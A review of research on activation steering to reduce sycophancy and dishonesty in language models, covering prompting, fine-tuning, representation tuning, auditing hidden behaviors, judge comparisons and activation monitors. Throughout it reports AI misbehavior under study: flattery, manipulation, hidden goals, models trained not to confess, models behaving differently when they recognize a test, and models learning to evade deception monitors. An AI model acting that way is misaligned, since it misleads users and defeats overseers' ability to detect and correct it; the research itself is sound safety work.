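At −1.5, the combination almost certainly over-corrected. Since the suggestions were random, a model that ignored them would still choose the suggested answer about 25% of the time if each question had four options. A rate of 9% suggests that the model was avoiding answers because the user had suggested them. Its accuracy without a suggestion had also fallen to 24%, so the damage went beyond how it responded to suggestions.

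*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a theory of how prompting and steering interact, in which both change the model's "belief" about how it should behave. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of a behavior rose along an S-shaped curve as the prompt included more examples of it, and steering shifted that curve.

In a simple model of combining methods, each one multiplies the odds of a behavior by some factor. In Stickland and colleagues' test, steering with a coefficient of −1 divided the odds of choosing the suggested answer by about 3.5, and the prompt divided them by 1.9. The model predicts that using both would lower the rate from 71% to about 27%, but it fell to 18%. The two methods seem to have reinforced each other, although averages over many questions don't follow this model exactly.

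### Getting the same effect with less steering

The best evidence that prompting can reduce the amount of steering needed comes from summarization. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, but did not test sycophancy.

Steering alone damaged the summaries in two stages as the coefficient increased. First, the models invented facts that suited the vector. For example, with a positive-sentiment vector, they added happy events that weren't in the article. At higher coefficients, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before this happened.

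Prompting had almost no effect on quality, but it gave weaker control than steering in small models. In Llama 3 1B, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the average score from −0.08 to 0.27, while steering with a coefficient of 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective.

Combining steering and prompting gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, steering coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 with matching prompts moved average sentiment to about 0.5 and −0.5, respectively. Steering alone needed a coefficient about three times as large to get the same effect. If damage grows with the square of the coefficient, as the theory predicts for small coefficients, using a third of the coefficient would cause about a ninth of the damage.

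That advantage depends on reducing the coefficient. If the coefficient stays the same, adding a prompt could make the damage worse, especially above 1. Braun and colleagues therefore recommend combining prompting with steering only at moderate steering strengths.

Expecting the same benefit when reducing sycophancy is an extrapolation. A prompt for cheerful summaries and a vector for cheerfulness push toward the same behavior. For sycophancy, a prompt can specify disagreement only when the user is wrong, while a uniform vector pushes against agreement in every case. The prompt might limit this over-correction, but it apparently didn't at high steering strength in Stickland and colleagues' test.

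### Steering a fine-tuned model

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions they had used to build their steering vectors, then steered it. GPT-4 rated the model's open-ended replies for sycophancy out of 10.

Fine-tuning on the non-sycophantic answers left the score unchanged at 0.58. Subtracting the sycophancy vector then lowered it to 0.42, but the same steering lowered the original model's score to 0.26. Oddly, fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers lowered the score to zero.

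These results provide little evidence about combining steering with fine-tuning. The original model scored so low on sycophancy that there was hardly any to remove, and the fine-tuning taught it only to choose between the letters A and B. Panickssery and colleagues call the result a failure to generalize and acknowledge that they didn't optimize the fine-tuning. A method such as consistency training might combine with steering differently.

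For honesty, there is better evidence that a vector can still work after fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues found that one did in Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. They suggest that a developer could take a vector from a trusted version of a model and keep using it on later versions. But their fine-tuning made the model less honest, so the experiment doesn't show how much steering would add to fine-tuning for honesty.

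Stickland and colleagues used both fine-tuning and steering to make a model resist jailbreaks, rather than to reduce sycophancy or dishonesty. Fine-tuning lowered the jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 14.3%, and adding light steering lowered it to 13.4%. The steering also lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.26 points. They used the same data for fine-tuning and for the steering vector, which may explain why steering added so little.

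### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues tried to reduce the damage with a method called KL-then-steer. It trains the model so that steering changes its replies to ordinary requests as little as possible. For a batch of ordinary text x, the training loss is

loss = average over v of KL(new model steered with v, on x ‖ original model without steering, on x)

The loss is the KL divergence, which the theory of minimally invasive steering uses to measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, while the steered model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss closer to zero.

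The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a vector from 5 to 10 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair concerns an undesirable concept, such as crime or anger, and the other a harmless one, such as tennis.
2. Multiply the vector by a random number, positive or negative, and add it to the model's activations on ordinary conversations.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss, then repeat with a new vector. In one batch out of eight, leave out the vector so that the model also learns to behave normally without steering.
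4. After training, steer the model with the vector for the behavior of interest.

Training used 200,000 conversations and took about 12 hours on one GPU. In principle, such training could teach the model to ignore steering altogether. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still affected the model's responses to jailbreak prompts. They attribute this to the difference between those prompts and the ordinary conversations used in training.

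The same trained model was then tested on sycophancy, although it had not been trained with a sycophancy vector. Each cell lists the original model's result first, then the trained model's.

| Coefficient | Chose suggested answer (%) | Correct with a suggestion (%) | Correct without one (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 / 68 | 28 / 28 | 35 / 38 | 6.53 / 6.63 |
| −1 | 41 / 35 | 37 / 41 | 37 / 44 | 6.45 / 6.61 |
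| −1.5 | 28 / 22 | 33 / 39 | 33 / 38 | 6.13 / 6.24 |

The trained model was less sycophantic and more accurate at both steering strengths. At −1, steering lowered its MT-Bench score by only 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the original model. But at −1.5, the trained model lost 0.39 and the original 0.40, so the training did not visibly reduce the loss. The training helped more with a vector for refusing harmful requests, where a coefficient of −0.5 lowered the trained model's score by 0.20 points and the original's by 0.48. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so small differences could easily be noise.

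The trained model's accuracy also rose from 38% to 44% when the user didn't suggest an answer. The vector may partly encode a preference for correct answers, because each pair of examples contrasted the correct answer with the one the user suggested. Some of the apparent resistance to users' suggestions could therefore come from the model getting better at answering TruthfulQA questions.

KL-then-steer may suit jailbreaks better than sycophancy. Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary conversations, but users often state opinions or ask for feedback. If the original model flatters those users, the training rewards the steered model for flattering them too. Stickland and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer might avoid the problem by training only on conversations in which agreement is justified, which could also protect against over-correction.

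### Steering toward a trait during training

Preventative steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait while a model is being fine-tuned, then removes it. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). It can prevent a model from becoming sycophantic, even though it steers the model toward sycophancy during fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model medicine from replies that also happen to be sycophantic. On an invented scale, the replies have a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches level 5. If a steering vector adds 3 during fine-tuning, the weight changes need to add only 2, and the model's level is 2 once the developer removes the vector. With a vector that adds 5, fine-tuning would not need to make the weights any more sycophantic, though the model could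 still learn the medicine.

This method uses the vector only during fine-tuning, so the finished model's activations aren't disturbed when the model answers users. Chen, Arditi and colleagues report that the method limited sycophancy, hallucination and "evil" while preserving MMLU accuracy better than subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations.

Later work has tested the method mainly on emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Across these four datasets, an "evil" vector with a coefficient of 5 lowered the average rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 0.8%. Incoherent answers also fell, from 18.1% to 4.1%.

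The vector didn't prevent the model from learning harmless tasks. The model learned arithmetic with redefined symbols about as well as it did without steering, and it scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese with the vector and 41.6% without it. But it learned less of the bad advice. In the medical domain, 29.7% of its answers were misaligned with the vector, compared with 51.7% without it. This is useful when the advice is dangerous, but a sycophancy vector might similarly prevent a model from learning appropriate warmth.

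Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering blocked learning when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on grade-school math with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering, but stayed at 66% with a steering coefficient of 1 and fell to 38% with a coefficient of 5. A likely reason is that the steered model makes worse attempts, so it has fewer good ones to learn from. Accuracy still reached 91% when they instead used an "inoculation prompt", which tells the model to be evil during training.

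For sycophancy, the results since *Persona Vectors* are less encouraging. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Gemma 2 27B on sycophantic replies written entirely in capitals, aiming to teach it the capitals but not the sycophancy. Preventative steering did not suppress the sycophancy. Only three versions of their own method did, and only partly. These replace the vector with a small set of weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. The weights stay fixed during fine-tuning, and the developer removes them afterward.

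The steering vector may have been poor in that experiment. A base model follows instructions unreliably, so prompts did not produce clearly sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to compare. Riché and colleagues had to relax their quality checks and use the pairs with the largest difference in sycophancy, even if the text was incoherent. Preventative steering worked in one of two other experiments where prompts failed to bring out the unwanted behavior. The sycophancy result is therefore more a reason for caution about weak vectors than evidence that the method fails on chat models.

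Both papers tested whether a model acquires a trait from new training data, which is a different problem from removing sycophancy it already has. In the invented example, a vector that supplied more than 5 would push the weights below their starting level, but expecting this to remove existing sycophancy without side effects is an extrapolation.

### Training an honesty direction into the weights

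Representation tuning builds the effect of a vector into the model permanently. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, first found an honesty direction in Llama 2 13B Chat by comparing activations on true and false answers, with prompts telling the model to be honest or dishonest. He then fine-tuned the attention weights in layers 11 to 17 so that the model's own activations would point more closely in that direction. The main part of the training loss is

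0.5 × (1 − cos(h, v)) / 2

where cos(h, v) is the cosine similarity between an activation and the honesty vector. The loss is 0 if they point the same way, 0.25 if they are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are opposite. A smaller term rewards the correct answer letter, which helps to keep the text from degenerating.

Ackerman compared this with steering and with fine-tuning on answer letters alone. The open-ended test used 20 morally ambiguous questions and 21 situations that reward lying, such as selling holidays at a resort with many complaints. GPT-4 compared each reply with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the new reply more honest, then how often less honest, and the rest were ties.

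| Method | Moral questions (%) | Incentives to lie (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 50 / 20 | 52 / 38 |
| Fine-tuning on answer letters | 30 / 35 | 38 / 14 |
| Representation tuning | 60 / 15 | 76 / 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave broadly similar ratings. Representation tuning was the only method with a statistically clear gain on each set. In a direct comparison across all 41 prompts, GPT-4 rated representation tuning more honest than steering 54% of the time and less honest 27%, but this difference could be due to chance. Representation tuning also clearly improved answers to questions about common misconceptions, while steering had little effect.

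The tuned models' perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed close to the original model's, which suggests little loss of capability, but Ackerman used no other capability measure. Ackerman also noticed that the tuned models seemed more sensitive to small prompt changes, and that too much tuning could produce gibberish.

The honesty-tuned model showed a "compulsive earnestness" even where a white lie might be acceptable. Honesty steering causes a similar problem in games and fiction, but a developer can switch off a steering vector for a particular conversation, whereas reversing a change to the weights means loading another version of the model.

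Ackerman didn't test sycophancy. An anti-sycophancy direction might work in the same way. But if that direction also opposes justified agreement, as Buchan's did, training would also build the over-correction into the model.

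## Uses in auditing, monitoring and deployed models

A compulsively earnest model like Ackerman's might annoy users, but it could help researchers find out what the original model conceals. Wang and colleagues made this argument when they compared honesty methods. A developer could make an honest version of a model and question it about the original without ever releasing it, so side effects that made it unfit for sale would matter much less.

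An auditor can tolerate some losses from steering that customers wouldn't. Someone checking whether a model has a hidden goal doesn't need it to write good essays. But the damage can also make the model's answers unreliable. The model may fail to recall relevant facts or describe them incoherently, and a vector that encourages admissions may produce false ones.

Making a model more honest can also change the behavior under investigation. *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes models that researchers had trained to obey a hidden instruction and then fine-tuned to report on themselves honestly. The models often stopped obeying the instruction but still claimed to obey it. That claim was now false, though it would still give an auditor accurate information about the original model. A researcher who counted it as an honest admission would overestimate how well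 the honesty training worked, and according to the post, this may affect some of Wang and colleagues' results.

### Finding hidden behaviors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a test of whether such testimony helps. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter one, KTO, explicitly penalized confessions.

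An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, tries to identify each behavior:

1. It chats with the model, choosing its own questions and system prompts. In most configurations it also has one extra tool.
2. If that tool is steering, each question returns an ordinary reply and a steered one for comparison.
3. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior.
4. A judge model counts the investigation as a success if any guess is right. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

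Herbster and colleagues gave the agent their own honesty vector, applied with the target and mirror methods, and tested it on the models trained on documents.

| Steering available to the agent | Discovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42–0.44 |
| AuditBench's own honesty vector | 0.35–0.39 |
| Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector | 0.83–0.91 |

Across all 56 models, steering with the benchmark's own vector lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, from 35.5% without steering. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered with this vector often admitted to misalignment they did not have, which led the agent to investigate false leads.

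Sheshadri and colleagues made their vector from a single pair of replies and added it to every token at layer 40. Herbster and colleagues made theirs from 50 scenarios and steered selectively, at layer 26 in their main experiments. They credit both the training examples and the selective methods, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

The high discovery rates support Wang and colleagues' argument. Target steering was one of the two methods that achieved these rates, even though it had badly damaged Llama's answers to ordinary requests. Evidently, a model can still reveal the information an auditor wants after steering has made it a much worse assistant.

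The score is a poor measure of false confessions, however, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 have a hidden behavior, and that steering makes nine of them confess but also makes 18 of the other 90 confess falsely. The discovery rate would be 90%, but only a third of the confessions would be true. Steering models with no hidden behavior and counting their confessions would show how common false confessions are.

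Steering also may not have been necessary. Sheshadri and colleagues report similar success on the same kinds of models with a tool that doesn't alter their activations. An auxiliary model writes up to 100 openings of varied texts, and the target model continues them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with KTO. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those for the newer vector, because Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments.

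Models trained on documents were also easier to audit. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 points. Herbster and colleagues' AuditBench results don't cover this group, so it is unknown how much their vector helps in auditing the hardest models.

An auditor may be able to detect sycophancy without getting the model to confess. The auditing agent reliably found the models that flattered everyone by talking to them. It found deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs by chatting, and in 41 when it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool. Models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers were harder to detect, and none of the tools that use a model's activations helped. The agent had more success when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model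 invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated such users.

Herbster and colleagues are about 90% confident that their methods and vector work very well for audits before release. They are about 40% confident that the same approach can run continuously without someone choosing a layer and calibrating the boundary for each deployment, so this estimate doesn't apply to developers who are willing to do both. The audit figure seems high for models that learned from conversations, given how little any tool helped with the hardest of those models. The gap between the two estimates is reasonable, since an auditor usually has access to activations and time to calibrate.

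### Giving judge models something to compare

Steered replies can also help a judge model evaluate the original replies. A judge given only one piece of advice may miss subtle manipulation because it has nothing more honest to compare it with. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), which gives the judge a steered reply for comparison.

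They start with one honest reply, y, to a question. They then add an instruction to manipulate the user and search for the vector v that makes the honest reply most likely despite the instruction. The search minimizes

loss = −Σ log P(next token of y | earlier tokens, manipulative prompt, v)

For each reply under evaluation, the same model writes a second reply with v added to its activations. The judge reads both replies, but only its score for the original counts.

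The main test used advice from Gemma 2 2B. In some cases the prompt told the model to manipulate the user, for example by implying false expertise or inventing a shortage. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how well each judge separated manipulative replies from ordinary ones using AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random manipulative reply as more manipulative than a random ordinary one. Averaged over nine kinds of manipulation, the steered alternative raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.893 to 0.946 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.859 to 0.929.

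They also tested sycophancy by asking the model for feedback on poems that the user either claimed to like or wanted assessed objectively. This table pools all the replies in each test, so its figures for GPT-4.1 are lower than the average above.

| Judge | Manipulation, reply alone | Manipulation, with alternative | Sycophancy, reply alone | Sycophancy, with alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.848 |
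| GPT-4.1 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

JUSSA helped the stronger judge detect manipulation but made it worse at detecting sycophancy, which it already detected easily. The weaker judge had the opposite results. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits when it has room to improve and is capable enough to use the comparison. Judges are now much stronger than the ones tested, so JUSSA may help them little with sycophancy this obvious.

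Steering had an advantage over simpler ways of producing an alternative. On manipulation, GPT-4.1 scored 0.911 with a steered alternative and 0.876 with one from a prompt asking for honesty. It scored only 0.778 when the alternative was another sample from the same model, which was lower than with no alternative. Part of steering's advantage could come from style, because steered replies more often mentioned that an AI had written them.

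Eshuijs and colleagues argue that steering suits evaluation better than deployment because users never see the steered text in evaluation. They also say that ineffective steering leaves the original assessment intact, but their results cast doubt on this. An uninformative alternative can mislead the judge, as the extra sample did. GPT-4.1 nano's ranking score on pairs it had initially judged correctly also fell from 0.980 to 0.785 after it saw the steered alternatives.

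### Monitoring without steering

*Persona Vectors*, which introduced preventative steering, also proposed using persona vectors to measure traits without steering. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as sycophancy. The dot product of an activation with that direction gives a reading, as it does in selective steering, where the reading determines whether a token is changed. A monitor records the reading without changing the activation.

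A developer could take a reading at the end of a user's prompt to estimate whether the reply will be sycophantic. If the reading is high, the system could ask the model for a second answer or save the conversation for review. In the *Persona Vectors* experiments, these readings predicted traits well when prompts strongly encouraged or discouraged them, but less reliably when the differences were subtle.

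The same measurement can help filter training data. For each training example, a developer compares the readings for the reply in the data and the reply the model would have written itself. If the first reading is 4 and the second is 1, training on the example is likely to make the model more sycophantic. The developer can then remove or rewrite the example.

Neither use adds anything to the deployed model's activations, so neither can directly make its text less fluent or accurate. But a direction like Buchan's, which responds to both factual and sycophantic agreement, would flag replies that confirm a correct statement. If a developer deleted every flagged reply from the training data, this might cause the same over-correction as steering.

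*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that monitors for dishonesty built from simple classifiers trained on activations identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for tests of such monitors often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. A detector might be recognizing the trained behavior instead of a lie. Their own test models include 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they checked in the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

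*Avoiding AI Deception* examines another risk, which arises when a monitor is used to train a model. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it lying could become honest, or it could learn to lie without being detected. A monitor that only observes a finished model doesn't create this pressure to evade detection.

### Developers' tests before release

Anthropic has used steering to check whether its models behave well only because they recognize a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes experiments that inhibited internal signs of this recognition. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that Anthropic's researchers had found that the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training. Sparse-autoencoder features related to testing also became more active. The researchers steered along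 those features, then observed the model in scenarios that tempted it to misbehave and in longer audits.

A later system card from Anthropic also covers deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge in its steered tests. The steering targets the model's awareness of being evaluated, not sycophancy itself. If a model becomes more sycophantic when it no longer recognizes a test, its score without steering may understate its sycophancy.

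Side effects make such results hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The extra cooperation could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks no one is testing it. It could also be a side effect of steering, since Li and Kasneci found that even steering toward concise replies raised compliance with harmful requests. Steering the model with vectors for several unrelated traits, at the same relative strength, would help distinguish these explanations.

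These uses are all in testing. In the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model, GPT-4o flattered users and endorsed bad ideas after an update in April 2025. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, then restored the previous version. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Its public account doesn't mention activation steering, though a company could steer a deployed model without announcing it.

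OpenAI's later *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to give its usual answer and then a separate "confession" about it. Training still rewards the answer for qualities such as helpfulness, but rewards the confession only for honesty. As in Wang and colleagues' proposal, the honest report doesn't have to be the answer users receive, but here it comes from the deployed model itself rather than from a damaged copy.

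### What deployment would require

Steering could still be useful as a quick repair. Retraining takes time, and restoring an earlier version of the model works only if that version lacks the fault. A developer can build a steering vector in minutes and switch it off if it causes problems. A company that runs someone else's open model may also prefer steering to fine-tuning, because steering leaves the weights unchanged.

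Herbster and colleagues argue more broadly for leaving steering on. Prompt filters can catch malicious instructions, but not dishonesty that comes from fine-tuning or from the incentives of a task. Steering acts on the activations whatever the cause of the dishonesty, and their honesty vector helped with all three causes. Selective methods could, in principle, stay on all the time and change little when the model is already honest.

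The same rate of steering errors can do more harm in a deployed assistant than in an audit, mainly because the assistant writes far more replies. If steering spoils one reply in a thousand, an auditor who generates a thousand replies loses one, while an assistant that writes ten million a day spoils 10,000. A single mistake in an audit can matter more, since a missed hidden behavior could reach every user after release. But an auditor can check a steered confession against the unsteered model's behavior, while a user may have no way to recognize a bad steered answer.

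Steering a deployed model requires access to its activations. Companies that build their own models or run open-weight ones have this access, but customers who use a model through an ordinary API don't, unless the provider offers steering as a service, as Goodfire did with Auto Steer.

The developer next needs to find a layer and a strength, which can take many trials. They can't just copy a layer from another model. Testing all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B at five strengths, with 112 scenarios each, takes 44,800 replies. Herbster and colleagues suggest concentrating on the middle layers and using fewer scenarios, because the differences between layers are large. Testing 20 layers at the same five strengths, with 30 scenarios each, would take 3,000 replies.

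Once chosen, steering costs almost nothing to run for one user at a time. Herbster and colleagues measured these times on four high-end graphics processors:

| Method on Llama 3.3 70B | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 |
| Uniform | 60.62 |
| Target | 60.84 |
| Mirror | 61.29 |

The differences are about 1% at most, and the unsteered model wasn't the fastest, so they are probably noise. Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 gigabytes.

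Commercial systems usually process many requests together, a setting Herbster and colleagues did not test. If only some users need steering, the serving software must apply the right vector to each request in a batch. Steering the prompt could also require extra computation. Providers often store and reuse the results of processing a long prompt that many users share, but results stored without steering would be wrong for a steered request. The developer could steer only the reply instead, but this was much less effective for honesty in both Llama and Qwen.

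Steering needs to be checked again after each update to the model. Herbster and colleagues' vector still worked after modest fine-tuning, but they were only about 60% confident that vectors from a trusted model would still work after realistic changes. Even if the vector still works, an update might shift where ordinary text falls relative to the boundary that selective steering uses. It is also unclear whether Herbster and colleagues' methods work on mixture-of-experts models, a common type that uses only part of the network for each token.

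The developer also needs to test conversations as long as users' real ones. The longest conversations Herbster and colleagues tested ran for ten turns, which was enough to show repetition increasing under uniform steering. Assistants now work on tasks that last for hours, so errors can accumulate over far more text. Tests for sycophancy should include some long conversations where the user makes justified corrections in later turns. Otherwise the developer might release a model that resists pressure well at first but rejects every correction by the twentieth turn.
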